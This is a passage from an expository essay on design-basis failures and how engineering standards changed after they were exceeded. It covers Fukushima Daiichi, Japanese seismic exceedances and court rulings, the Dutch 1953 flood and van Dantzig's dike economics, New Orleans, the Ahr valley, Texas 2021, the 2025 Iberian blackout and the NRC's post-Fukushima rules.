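Units 1, 2 and 3 were running when the earthquake struck at 14:46, and all three shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel gives off heat after shutdown, about 6% of full power at first and roughly 0.5% a day later, so it needs cooling water for months. The shaking brought down a transmission tower and damaged a substation, but the diesel generators started within about a minute, and the plant operated as designed for about 40 minutes.

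Three minutes after the earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned of a 3 m tsunami, well below the design height. It raised the figure to 6 m at 15:15 and to 10 m or more at 15:30, after the first wave had arrived. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, who had heard about the 15.7 m calculation in 2008, learned of the first two warnings from television.

The water disabled 12 of the plant's 13 diesel generators. It also flooded switchgear, seawater pumps and the batteries of Units 1, 2 and 4, which supplied the DC power for instruments and valves. The reactors then lost cooling at very different times, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

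| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery power after the wave | Lost | Lost | Kept until the batteries ran down |
| Last installed cooling system stopped | 11 March, about when the wave hit | 14 March, about 13:30 | 13 March, 02:45 |
| Water injection began | 12 March, 05:46 | 14 March, evening | 13 March, 09:25 |
| Time without active cooling | About 14 hours | 5 to 15 hours | Over 6 hours |
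| Hydrogen explosion | 12 March, 15:36 | None | 14 March, 11:01 |

Unit 1 had isolation condensers, tanks of water that turn the reactor's steam back into water without a pump. Their control circuit was meant to be fail-safe. If it lost DC power, it signaled all the valves to close, as it would if a pipe had broken. Two of these valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them, and needed AC power to reopen. The operators had also closed a valve on one condenser shortly before the wave because the reactor was cooling too fast.

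With their instruments dead, the operators at first assumed a condenser was working. At about 18:30 they became sure it was not, but the site's emergency centre did not fully understand this until 23:50. Computer simulations suggest that the water had fallen to the top of the fuel within three hours of the earthquake and below the bottom within five.

The same loss of power helped Unit 2. Its operators had started a steam-driven pump just before the power failed, and the valves on that system stayed open. The pump ran for almost three days with nobody able to control it.

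Unit 3 still had batteries, so its operators could run two steam-driven systems in turn. On 13 March they shut down the second one, fearing it would fail, and planned to inject water with a diesel fire pump instead. But they could not open the valves needed to lower the reactor pressure. Workers spent about two hours collecting car batteries and another hour connecting them. The National Research Council doubts that the fire pump could have delivered enough pressure even if the valves had opened.

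Trouble at one reactor also delayed work at the others. The explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables that workers had laid to restore power, and the one at Unit 3 destroyed a fire engine and hoses. Hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed through shared vent pipes into the Unit 4 building, which exploded on 15 March even though its reactor held no fuel.

Units 5 and 6 avoided core damage. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 stood above the flood and kept running. Plant staff had prepared a cable to link the two units, and by 05:00 on 12 March it was carrying power to Unit 5. Both reactors were already shut down and gave off less heat, so staff had time to improvise.

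### What the safeguards shared

| Safeguard | Why it seemed independent | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power | Six lines | Shaking damaged a tower and substation equipment |
| Water-cooled generators | At least one spare for each reactor | Flooded basements and seawater pumps at 4 m |
| Air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 | Separate building, no seawater needed | Their switchgear was in a basement that flooded |
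| Batteries | No generator needed for several hours | Flooding in Units 1, 2 and 4 |
| Unit 1's isolation condensers | No pump needed | Valves that closed when battery power failed |
| Power from a neighbouring reactor | Separate generators | Flooding at the neighbour, except at Units 5 and 6 |

The water did not reach the air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 themselves, but they had no way to deliver their power. The American Nuclear Society later asked whether plants should house at least one generator, with its fuel and switchgear, away from the others.

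An extra generator can add little protection when a single cause can disable the whole group. If each generator has a 2% chance of failing when needed and failures are independent, two fail together once in 2,500 demands and three once in 125,000. If 5% of failures instead come from a cause that disables every generator in the group, two fail together about once in 730 demands and three about once in 1,000. The third generator would add much more protection on higher ground, where a flood that disabled the others might not reach it.

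The emergency plans depended on the same equipment. The accident manuals covered only causes inside the plant and relied on operators being able to read their instruments and work their controls. The event also impaired the last layer of defence in depth, the emergency response outside the plant. A centre 5 km away was supposed to coordinate that response, but damaged roads and traffic kept some of its staff away, it lost nearly all its communications, and high radiation forced those present to leave on 14 March.

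A single surviving power supply made a large difference at the other plants on the coast. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, four plants lost 16 of their 18 outside power lines and 24 of their 36 generators. Fukushima Daini lost nine of its 12 generators, but one outside line held, and the plant's staff brought all four reactors under control.

### Four plants that avoided a meltdown

| Plant | Protection or design value | Observed | Main damage |
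|---|---|---|---|
| Blayais, France, December 1999 | Dikes of 4.75 to 5.2 m | Water to about 5.0–5.3 m | Flooded safety pumps at two reactors |
| Madras, India, December 2004 | Pump-house floor 3 m above normal sea level | About 4.9 m above normal | Flooded seawater pumps |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan, July 2007 | Design shaking for each reactor | 1.2 to 3.8 times the design | Transformer fire, leaks, sunken ground |
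| North Anna, United States, August 2011 | 0.12 g on rock | About 0.26 g | Minor cracks, shifted fuel casks |

At Blayais, on the Gironde estuary, a storm surge coincided with a high tide, and the wind raised waves on top of both. The designers had allowed for tide and surge but not for those waves. Water entered underground rooms and disabled one of the two sets of pumps that supplied Unit 1's essential cooling water, as well as emergency injection and containment spray pumps at Units 1 and 2. The storm had also cut some of the outside power lines, and diesel generators supplied two reactors for about three hours. EDF, the owner, had concluded in 1998 that the dikes should be 5.7 m high but had postponed the work. After the flood, it raised them to about 8 m, sealed openings and reviewed flood protection at its other plants. In 2013 the French regulator published a new flood guide that covers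 combinations of causes.

The Indian Ocean tsunami reached the Madras nuclear plant without warning. It flooded the pump house, but not the reactor building or the emergency generators, and operators safely shut down the one running reactor. The regulator allowed it to restart about a week later, and India opened a tsunami warning centre in 2007. The flood also led Japanese officials to study flooding with their own utilities, and from that work they knew by 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi.

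The ground motion at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's plant on the Sea of Japan, was the largest exceedance of the four. The shaking did no major damage to safety systems, but a transformer burned for about two hours and a little radioactive water reached the sea. Epstein says TEPCO initially covered up the releases. A step of up to 1.6 m opened in the filled ground between buildings. The earthquake also broke underground fire pipes, and their water flooded the basement of Unit 1's reactor building.

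All seven reactors stayed shut for at least 21 months. TEPCO raised the design shaking from 450 gal to as much as 2,300 gal and strengthened pipes and supports. It also added fire engines and an earthquake-resistant emergency building, both at this plant and at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2011 Yoshida's team worked from the Fukushima Daiichi building, which had opened eight months earlier, and pumped water into the reactors with fire engines.

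At North Anna in Virginia, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake produced shaking about twice the plant's design value for structures on rock. The strong motion lasted only about three seconds, and much of it was at high frequencies, which do little damage to heavy structures. The reactors shut down and lost outside power. All four emergency generators started, but one stopped within an hour because a badly fitted gasket leaked coolant, and operators replaced it with a spare generator. The leak was unrelated to the earthquake. Twenty-five casks of spent fuel, each weighing over 100 tonnes, slid by up to 11 cm. After weeks of inspections, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed a restart in November. In March 2012 it asked every American plant for a new analysis of its earthquake and flood hazards, and it says this work is now complete.

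### Counting the exceedances

In May 2014, the Fukui District Court ordered Kansai Electric not to run Units 3 and 4 at its Ohi plant. The court relied heavily on the fact that shaking had exceeded the design basis five times at four plants in under ten years, in a country with fewer than 20 nuclear sites.

The court's five cases are Nagasawa's seven without Hamaoka and Fukushima Daini. Epstein gives no reading above the design value for Daini, so Nagasawa and Epstein are probably using different measures. One can compare a design value with the peak acceleration in a building's foundations, or compare the whole curve of shaking strength against vibration period. At Shika, the observed curve exceeded the design curve only at some periods.

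The 2006 guidelines described the design shaking, like the design tsunami, as "extremely rare" without giving a probability. If that meant 1 in 10,000 per year at each site, we would expect 0.017 exceedances of the design shaking in the roughly 170 site-years that Japan's 17 sites accumulated in the decade to March 2011. There were five, or one per 34 site-years, which is about 300 times the expected rate.

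That comparison is unfair because the decade was an active one and because it counts the 2011 earthquake twice, at Onagawa and at Fukushima Daiichi. A fairer test starts in 1966, when Japan's first commercial reactor began operating, and counts earthquakes instead of plants. Assuming that no exceedance happened before 2005, this gives four earthquakes in about 530 site-years. The best estimate is then one in about 130 site-years, with a 90% range from one in 60 to one in 390. If the rate were one in 10,000 site-years, the chance of four or more such earthquakes would be about 1 in 3 million.

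Even if "extremely rare" meant a 10% chance in a plant's 40-year life, or about 1 in 380 a year, the chance of four or more such earthquakes would be only 5%. The design values were almost certainly too low as a group.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Kansai Electric responded that three of the five cases came from earthquakes on the plate boundary, which work differently from those on the inland faults near Ohi. It added that three of the cases involved standards older than those of 2006, and that it had taken the two 2007 earthquakes into account. Its main argument was that none of the five had seriously damaged important safety equipment, so exceeding the design basis did not necessarily mean an accident.

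The judges were not convinced, because each of the failed estimates had also used the best knowledge of its time and they saw no reason to trust the one for Ohi more. They doubted that the equipment had survived unharmed, because investigators still disagreed about whether shaking had contributed to the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. They also argued that designers add margin to cover flaws in materials, welds and maintenance, so a plant that survives an overload may simply have had few such flaws.

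The last argument goes too far. Reserve strength has physical causes that engineers can calculate, and inspectors can examine a plant after an earthquake. But the survivals are weaker evidence than the company implied. Excluding Fukushima Daiichi, there were four exceedances without serious damage. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, that record is compatible with a chance of serious damage as high as 53% each time. Even if we treat the 15 reactors involved as independent, the upper bound is 18%. Shaking also caused a switchboard at Onagawa to short-circuit and burn in 2011.

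The survival of several reactors through strong shaking is almost no evidence of how they would fare in a flood. At Blayais, Madras, Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, flooding disabled important pumps or generators each time the water rose above the level of protection. Four cases are few, and people choose such cases because something went wrong, but the physical reason for the pattern is clear enough.

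A high court overturned the Ohi ruling in July 2018, finding that the company had not underestimated the earthquake (The Japan Times, 2018). In another suit, 116 plaintiffs argued that the regulator had failed to allow for variation around the average of past earthquakes. A lower court agreed, but the Osaka High Court reversed that decision in May 2026 (Jiji Press, *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors*, 2026).

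In the 2014 case, Kansai Electric called shaking above 700 gal at Ohi hardly conceivable, although its own calculation for three faults breaking together had reached 759 gal. The regulator has since approved a design value of 856 gal, according to Kansai Electric Power's *Measures against Potential Massive Earthquakes*. The cliff edge of 1,260 gal is now 1.47 times the design value, down from 1.8, unless the company has since strengthened the plant.

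## When floods and cold exceed what dikes and power grids were built for

Dikes and power grids fail more often than nuclear plants do, and the design value, the event and the earlier warnings are well documented for several of the worst failures. Some of these failures happened because the event exceeded the design basis, but others happened in conditions the structures should have withstood, and a higher design value alone would not have prevented them.

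### The Netherlands, 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953 a storm drove the North Sea over the dikes of the south-western Netherlands. It killed 1,835 people and caused about 500 breaches, according to the final report (1962) of the Delta Committee, which the government set up 17 days after the storm. The sea reached 3.85 m above the Dutch reference level at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, where the previous record was 3.28 m in 1894.

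Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to hold the highest flood yet seen at each place. In 1939 P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland against their frequency. On logarithmic paper they fell close to a straight line, with no sign of an upper limit. A government committee began work on storm floods the same year and eventually calculated a level of 4.00 to 4.05 m for the year 2000, higher than the 1953 flood reached. By that standard, long stretches of dike were too low. Engineers used the new figures for some dikes in North Brabant and dammed one sea arm in 1950, but the war delayed most of the plans, and several people had reservations about the calculated level.

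After the flood, estimates of the design flood level rose quickly. By 18 May 1953 Johan van Veen, the Delta Committee's secretary, had added a high spring tide of 1.25 m to a storm surge of 3.50 m to get 4.75 m (van Veen 1953, *Voorlopige bepaling der Maatgevende SV-hoogten voor Hoek van Holland en Vlissingen*). The committee went further and settled on 5 m. In 1953 the surge had added 3.04 m to a modest tide of 0.81 m, and a few hours earlier it had been as high as 3.30 m. Had that peak met the highest tide of the season, simple addition gives 4.55 m, and a storm on a slightly different track could have produced a larger surge.

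The frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year came afterwards, when the committee asked statisticians how often the sea would reach 5 m. They called 5 m "not entirely unacceptable" as an estimate of the 1-in-10,000 level, "although on the low side". They had to extrapolate from a century of readings, only a handful of which were above 3 m, and the committee admitted that engineers could draw many acceptable curves through them. The committee also knew of disastrous floods in 1421, 1570, 1686 and 1775, but it could not include them in the calculation because nobody had measured how high the water rose.

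### How high a dike is worth building

David van Dantzig, a mathematician who advised the committee, asked at what height the cost of raising a dike further would exceed the flood losses it prevented. According to van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the best choice minimises the sum of the two:

total cost = *I*₀ + *kX* + *p*₀*V*e^(−α*X*)/*r*

Here *X* is the number of metres added, *I*₀ the fixed cost of starting work and *k* the cost per metre. The present dike has an annual chance *p*₀ of failing, which shrinks at the rate α as the dike rises. *V* is the value of everything behind it. The last term is the sum of money that, invested at the interest rate *r*, would cover the average yearly loss for ever. Setting the derivative to zero gives

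*X* = (1/α) ln[*p*₀*V*α/(*rk*)]

Van Dantzig's most cautious values for central Holland were a dike that fails at 4.25 m, with an annual chance of 0.0038, and property worth 10 billion guilders, which give an expected loss of 38 million guilders a year. He put the cost of raising the dike at 42 million guilders per metre, α at 2.6 per metre and the interest rate at 2% after subtracting economic growth. The first extra metre would remove 93% of the expected loss and, apart from the fixed cost, would pay for itself in little more than a year. The formula gives an increase of 1.83 m, to 6.1 m. Allowing for sinking land and doubling the property value *V* to cover lives and other things without a price, he reached 6.73 m. He thought this combination of worst cases too pessimistic and considered about 6 m safe enough.

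At the best height, the remaining annual chance of a flood is *rk*/(α*V*), here about 1 in 31,000, regardless of the dike's original height. Doubling the value of what lies behind the dike halves the acceptable probability but adds only 27 cm to the height, so a rough guess at the value of lives has a limited effect. Doubling the material damage of the 1953 flood to account for deaths would have valued each life lost at roughly a million guilders. Van Dantzig left the authorities to decide how to value lives, and wondered why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate in one particular year.

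Van Dantzig's 6 m and the committee's 5 m are compatible because 6 m is the sea level at which the dike breaks, while 5 m is the level at which it must still be completely safe, with some reserve above that. The committee judged a design level of 4.5 m too low to make economic sense for central Holland. For the south-west, where there was less property behind each dike, it accepted a chance of about 1 in 4,000.

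Van Dantzig's formula had a flaw that took half a century to correct. It allowed for growing wealth in the losses but kept the same probability of flooding after each round of building. Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls the solution "both incomplete and wrong". CPB's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) explains that when the economy grows, the best policy is to keep the expected yearly loss within fixed bounds, so the probability of flooding has to fall. If the value behind a dike grows by 2% a year, it triples in about 55 years, and a standard of 1 in 10,000 set in 1960 should have become about 1 in 30,000 by 2015. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* derives the improved policy, in which the owner raises the dike at regular intervals.

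Until January 2017, Dutch law required each dike to withstand a specified water level. It now sets a maximum annual probability that a stretch of dike fails, from any cause, and floods the land. Most of these limits are between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000. ENW's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*, a handbook by the Dutch network of flood experts, lists the considerations behind them: a basic level of protection for everyone, a cost-benefit analysis and the risk of many deaths at once. The basic level limits a person's annual chance of dying in a flood to at most 1 in 100,000, and the government wants everyone behind the dikes to have this protection by 2050.

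The change mattered because a dike can fail while the water is still below the top of the dike. Water that seeps underneath can wash out sand until the dike collapses. In August 2003, a peat canal dike at Wilnis slid away during a drought, with the canal at its normal level, because the dried peat had become too light to hold back the water.

### New Orleans, 2005

After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved a system of levees and floodwalls. The US Army Corps of Engineers designed them for the Standard Project Hurricane, defined as the most severe storm "reasonably characteristic" of the region. The Weather Bureau had developed it in 1959 using data on storms since 1900. For this coast, its central pressure was about 935 millibars (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The definition excluded the most extreme combinations of conditions, which the Corps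 reserved for a larger "probable maximum hurricane".

The planners thus decided which storms counted as characteristic, much as the Japanese engineers decided which earthquakes to list. In 1969 Hurricane Camille struck Mississippi, less than 100 km east of the city, with a pressure of around 900 millibars. The weather service issued a stronger Standard Project Hurricane in 1979, but the Corps did not redesign the system around it. Katrina came ashore in August 2005 at about 920 millibars, and its very large size raised the surge.

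In some places, then, the event was larger than the design basis. But in a 2006 review of the official engineering study, the National Academies pointed out that other parts of the system breached even though the water neither exceeded the authorised level nor came over the top. The task force that the Corps had set up to carry out the study attributed 46 of the 50 major breaches to overtopping and erosion. The other four, on the 17th Street, London Avenue and Industrial canals, were foundation failures that began before the water reached the top of the walls. On the 17th Street and London Avenue canals, which drain the middle of the city, the water never reached the top.

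These walls were concrete panels on steel sheets driven into an earth levee. As the water rose, the walls leaned away from the canal, and a gap opened between the steel and the soil. Water filled the gap and pushed against the steel down to its lower end. Only the land-side half of the levee was left to resist, and it slid on weak clay. The Corps had seen such a gap in a full-scale test of a similar wall in Louisiana in 1985, but did not allow for it in the design. The engineers had also averaged the strength of the soil over long stretches, which hid the weakest spots, and used a safety factor of only 1.3. Elsewhere, some walls stood as much as 60 cm lower than intended because the ground had sunk and the builders had relied on outdated height markers.

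A flood that rises above a wall's design level calls for a different remedy than a wall that fails below that level. Suppose a floodwall is designed for a water level that is exceeded once in 200 years on average, and that it always fails above that level. If it holds at all lower levels, its annual chance of failure is 0.5%. Now suppose poor soil also gives it a 30% chance of failing whenever the year's highest water is between the 1-in-50-year level and the design level, which happens in 1.5% of years. That adds 0.45 percentage points, so the wall fails about once in 105 years.

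| Option | Annual chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Leave the wall as it is | 0.95%, or 1 in 105 |
| Raise it to the 1,000-year level on the same soil | 0.67%, or 1 in 150 |
| Strengthen the foundation at the same height | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

Building the wall for an event five times rarer helps less than making it meet its original design. Anyone who judged the wall afterwards by counting only floods larger than its design event would miss nearly half of its failures, because those would happen in floods it was built to withstand. The official study attributed about two-thirds of the flooding in New Orleans to water that came through breaches.

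The Corps rebuilt the system for about 14 billion dollars and had most of it ready by the summer of 2011. The new system is much stronger than the old one, even though it is designed for a 100-year flood level and the Corps had claimed 200 to 300 years for the old system. The new figure comes from computer simulations of 152 hurricanes, including some stronger than the Standard Project Hurricane, and the new walls are designed to be overtopped without breaching.

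### The Ahr valley, 2021

On 14 and 15 July 2021 the Ahr, a usually shallow tributary of the Rhine in western Germany, flooded its valley and killed at least 134 people. The official flood maps, which relied on readings from the Altenahr gauge that started in the 1940s, had shown a much smaller danger. Before 2021 the highest reading was 236 cubic metres per second, in June 2016, and the calculated 100-year flood was 241, according to Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023). For their map of an extreme flood, officials multiplied the 100-year figure by 1.26, which gives about 304.

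The flood peak was between 1,000 and 1,200 cubic metres per second, three to four times the extreme scenario. It had to be estimated because the water destroyed the gauge before the peak. *Hochwasser Mitteleuropa, Juli 2021* (2021), from the German disaster research centre CEDIM, gave an early estimate of only about 500, similar to the flood of 1910. Researchers later used the marks the water had left to raise the estimate.

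The valley had flooded on this scale before. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Flooding in the Ahr Valley*, 64 people died in 1804 and 57 in 1910. A house wall in Dernau, a village below Altenahr, bears marks from both floods. In 2014, Thomas Roggenkamp and Jürgen Herget of Bonn estimated the flows from such marks and reconstructed cross-sections of the valley. Roggenkamp searched archives and used old maps, photographs and bridge drawings (University of Bonn, 2021). *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* (Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues, 2022) uses this work to estimate flows at Altenahr of about 1,090 cubic metres per second in 1804, with a range of 850 to 1,440, and about 500 in 1910.

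CEDIM explains that officials left these floods out because the maps used only a uniform series of measurements, and German guidance didn't require anything else. The rule has respectable reasons, since old marks are scattered, turning them into flows takes a lot of work, and engineers have since straightened many rivers. But even the lowest estimate for the 1804 flood is 3.5 times the 100-year figure. A 74-year record has a 48% chance of missing a flood that comes once a century on average, so the lack of a comparable flood in the gauge record was no reason to doubt the marks on the house.

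Vorogushyn and colleagues fitted an extreme value distribution to 74 years of gauge data from the Ahr and estimated a return period of more than 100 million years for the 2021 flood. When they added five floods from between 1804 and 1920, the estimate fell to about 8,600 years, with a 90% range from 2,600 to more than 58,700. They suspect that even this is too long, because the largest floods may come from a different process than the ordinary ones. Their data support this, since they include two such floods, in 1804 and 2021. If such a flood came once in 8,600 years, the chance of two or more in those 218 years would be about 1 in 3,000, and even at 2,600 years it would be about 1 in 300. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the Ahr draws attention for having flooded and the count starts in a flood year. But idw reports that sediment in the valley floor also shows that extreme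 floods have recurred there over the centuries.

Even with better statistics, the maps would not have been exact. In simulations, a flood like that of 1804 covered slightly less area than the 2021 flood, because in 2021 debris blocked the bridges and the river changed its bed. The Bonn researchers add that buildings now fill much more of the valley, so the water rises higher at the same flow. Vorogushyn and colleagues recommend basing the extreme maps on roughly a 1,000-year flood and showing the largest documented flood separately.

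By August 2023 the valley's planners were using a 100-year flow of about 480 cubic metres per second, twice the former figure and close to the flood of 1910, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of a parliamentary committee. New bridges must be designed for this flow, but a flood like the one in 2021 would bring more than twice as much water.

### Texas, February 2021

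Most of Texas has its own power grid, with few connections to neighbouring grids. The operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes a forecast before each winter. For 2020–21 it expected demand to peak at 57,699 megawatts, based on normal weather from 2004 to 2018. In its extreme case, modelled on the cold spell of February 2011, demand reached 67,208 megawatts. Its harshest assumption for outages was that about 14,000 megawatts of generating capacity would be broken or idle.

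ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, estimated that demand in mid-February 2021 would have reached 76,819 megawatts if everyone had had power. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable. ERCOT ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts in the early hours of 15 February, after the grid's frequency fell so low that more power stations would have disconnected automatically within minutes. Over 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths.

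Demand exceeded the extreme case by about 14%, but most of the shortfall came from the power stations. According to the joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, frozen equipment caused 44% of the outages and failures, and fuel problems, mainly with natural gas, caused another 31%. In 81% of the failures from freezing, the temperature was above the minimum the unit's owner said it could withstand, so the equipment, like the canal walls in New Orleans, did not meet its stated design basis.

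The gas supply and the grid also depended on each other. Wells and processing plants froze, which left power stations short of fuel. Power cuts then shut down other gas facilities because their owners had not registered them as critical. The cold disabled many gas-fired stations at once, as water had disabled the generators at Fukushima Daiichi, although planners had assumed the stations would rarely fail together.

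Texas had received two clear warnings before 2021. In December 1989 the temperature in Houston fell to −14 °C, colder than the −11 °C of 2021, and the grid operator had to cut power for the first time. The state's utility commission recommended, but did not require, protecting equipment against frost. In February 2011 more than 200 generating units failed or ran at reduced power, and rolling power cuts affected 3.2 million customers. The federal inquiry found that many owners had not kept up the measures recommended after 1989, and repeated much of the advice. The legislature then required reports on winter preparations, and NERC issued voluntary guidance, but neither set a temperature that power stations had to withstand.

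Within four months of the 2021 event, the state made protection against cold compulsory. In September 2022 the commission adopted a rule based on extreme three-day wind chill in each part of the state. NERC's national standard uses the coldest 0.2% of winter hours since January 2000. With about 2,160 hours in a winter, an average winter includes about four hours below that temperature. Starting in 2000 also leaves out the cold of December 1989. The NERC standard may be a sensible minimum for old equipment, but it is much less demanding than the standard for a Dutch dike.

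### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Extreme weather did not cause the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main 400-kilovolt lines. European operators keep enough reserve for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts of generation, and the inquiry by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the first large group of disconnections came to somewhat more than 2,000 megawatts.

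The loss of generation was smaller than the one the reserves were meant to cover, but the grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Power stations disconnected in response to high voltage, and each disconnection raised it further. The voltage passed 435 kilovolts only after several stations had disconnected. Near Granada, a transformer serving about 355 megawatts had switched off while the main line was at about 418 kilovolts, within the limit. The grid collapsed within seconds of passing its design value, but it had reached that value because equipment disconnected too early. A larger reserve of generation would not have helped, because planners had sized the reserve for a different kind of failure.

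### How quickly the standards changed

| Case | Design value | Observed | Known beforehand | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1953 | Highest earlier flood, 3.28 m at Hook of Holland | 3.85 m | Official estimate of 4.00–4.05 m | Provisional level in under four months, law in 1958 |
| New Orleans, 2005 | Hurricane of about 935 millibars | About 920 millibars | Camille in 1969, wall test in 1985 | New system mostly built in six years |
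| Ahr, 2021 | 241 m³/s (100-year), about 304 (extreme) | 1,000–1,200 m³/s | Floods of 1804 and 1910 | 100-year flow doubled within about two years |
| Texas, 2021 | Demand of 67,208 MW, about 14,000 MW unavailable | 76,819 MW and 34,000 MW | Cold of 1989 and 2011 | Law in four months, temperature rule in 19 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | 6.1 m | About 13 m | Calculation of up to 15.7 m | New national rules in 28 months |

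In each of these cases, somebody had evidence of a larger event, but the design left it out because of a rule about what counted as evidence. The German maps used only uniform measurements, the Corps considered only characteristic storms, and the Japanese method counted only earthquakes on record in the same place. Such rules make estimates consistent and easy to defend, but they tend to exclude the largest events, which are rare and therefore the worst documented.

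TEPCO had a harder decision than ERCOT, so Texas had the weaker excuse for waiting. Specialists disputed the forecast of an earthquake off Fukushima, whereas ERCOT's grid had failed in the cold twice within 32 years. Protecting a power station from frost also costs far less than building a breakwater.

Catastrophes changed the standards within months or a few years, while smaller failures and calculations mostly led to advice. After the Ahr flood of 1910, the regional government drew up plans for flood defences in the 1920s, but construction of the nearby Nürburgring race track delayed the work and the defences were never built. The 2011 power cuts in Texas lasted hours instead of days, and the state responded by asking for reports.

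Building protection to a new design standard also takes far longer than setting the standard. The Dutch had a provisional flood level by the summer of 1953 but did not finish the last major barrier of the Delta Works until 1997. The New Orleans flood protection system that Congress approved weeks after Hurricane Betsy was still incomplete when Katrina hit 40 years later.

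## Rules written for events beyond the design basis

However high engineers build a wall, a larger event remains possible. Nuclear regulators have therefore added rules that start from a failure, such as the loss of all AC power, and require the plant's owner to keep the fuel cool whatever the cause. Regulators can write such a rule without estimating how often a 13 m tsunami strikes. But the backup equipment has to survive the event too, so the owner still has to consider how large an event could be when deciding where to store the equipment.

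### Blackouts and severe accidents before 2011

American designers had assumed that at least one emergency generator would start after a loss of outside power. In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study found that losing outside power and the emergency generators together, a station blackout, could contribute substantially to the risk of core damage. The station blackout rule of 1988 required every plant to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover. The time depended on the number of emergency generators, their reliability, how often the site lost outside power and how long restoring it was likely to take. Most plants had to cope for four or eight hours.

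In 2003 the NRC estimated that the rule had cut the annual chance of core damage from a blackout by about 3.2 in 100,000 per reactor, slightly more than it had expected. Across roughly 100 reactors, that would prevent about one such accident every 310 years. Part of the gain came from better testing and maintenance of generators. But owners calculated the coping times from records of past power failures, most of which ended within hours. At Fukushima Daiichi, workers needed nine days to reconnect the first reactor to outside power.

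Plants had two other sets of plans. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry wrote severe-accident guidelines, which tell operators what to try once fuel starts to melt. Owners adopted them voluntarily by the end of 1998. After Fukushima, NRC inspectors found that every plant had the guidelines but many had not kept up the training. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC also ordered plants to prepare for losing a large area to fire or explosion. Owners bought portable pumps for this, but nobody required them to protect the pumps from floods or earthquakes.

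### Three phases of coping

In July 2011 the NRC's task force on Fukushima found no imminent danger at American plants, but described the rules for events beyond the design basis as a patchwork. It proposed that plants be able to cope with a blackout for 8 hours with installed equipment alone and for 72 hours with additional equipment, and that they arrange outside help in advance.

The order that the NRC issued in March 2012 went further and set no time limit. Owners had to assume that an external event had cut all AC power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on the site. They had to plan for three phases:

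1. At first, operators rely on installed equipment, mainly steam-driven pumps and batteries. They switch off whatever they can spare to make the batteries last longer.
2. Crews then bring out portable generators and pumps stored on the site. The generators recharge the batteries and the pumps supply water.
3. Finally, equipment arrives from elsewhere and keeps the plant cool indefinitely. The industry set up two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to deliver it within 24 hours.

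The industry calls the scheme FLEX. Each site keeps one set of the main equipment for each reactor, plus a spare set, with standard connectors so that a pump from one plant fits another.

Portable pumps can cool a reactor after shutdown because a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts gives off only about 15 megawatts of heat one day later. Heating a kilogram of water from 20 °C and boiling it away takes 2.6 megajoules, so 350 litres a minute is enough, which a fire engine can easily supply. Pressure is the harder problem because water in a boiling-water reactor is at about 70 times atmospheric pressure, far more than a fire pump can overcome. Operators must first lower the pressure by opening valves that need battery power, which Unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi lacked.

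In the second phase, crews must therefore connect a generator before the batteries run out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the batteries last 8 hours and crews typically need 4 hours, but take more than 8 hours about 8% of the time. If debris and darkness double the typical time, the chance of being too late rises from 8% to 50%. Switching off equipment to stretch the batteries to 12 hours lowers these two figures to about 1% and 21%. The example shows why an exercise on a clear day gives too favourable a picture, and why a few more hours of battery life can be worth more than another pump.

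### The dispute of 2019

While owners bought equipment, they also had to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with current methods. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), a law firm's summary, describes how a permanent rule was to connect the two efforts. The staff's 2016 draft would have required owners to protect the portable equipment against the recalculated hazards and to combine the new strategies with their existing emergency procedures.

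On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved a shorter rule by three votes to two, along party lines according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. The rule, 10 CFR 50.155, made the 2012 orders permanent and generally applicable (NRC, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, 2019). Reactors must be able to cool the core and the fuel pool and preserve the containment after losing all normal and emergency power and the means of transferring heat to the environment. Owners had two years to comply, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. But they need to protect the portable equipment only against natural events of the size assumed in the original design.

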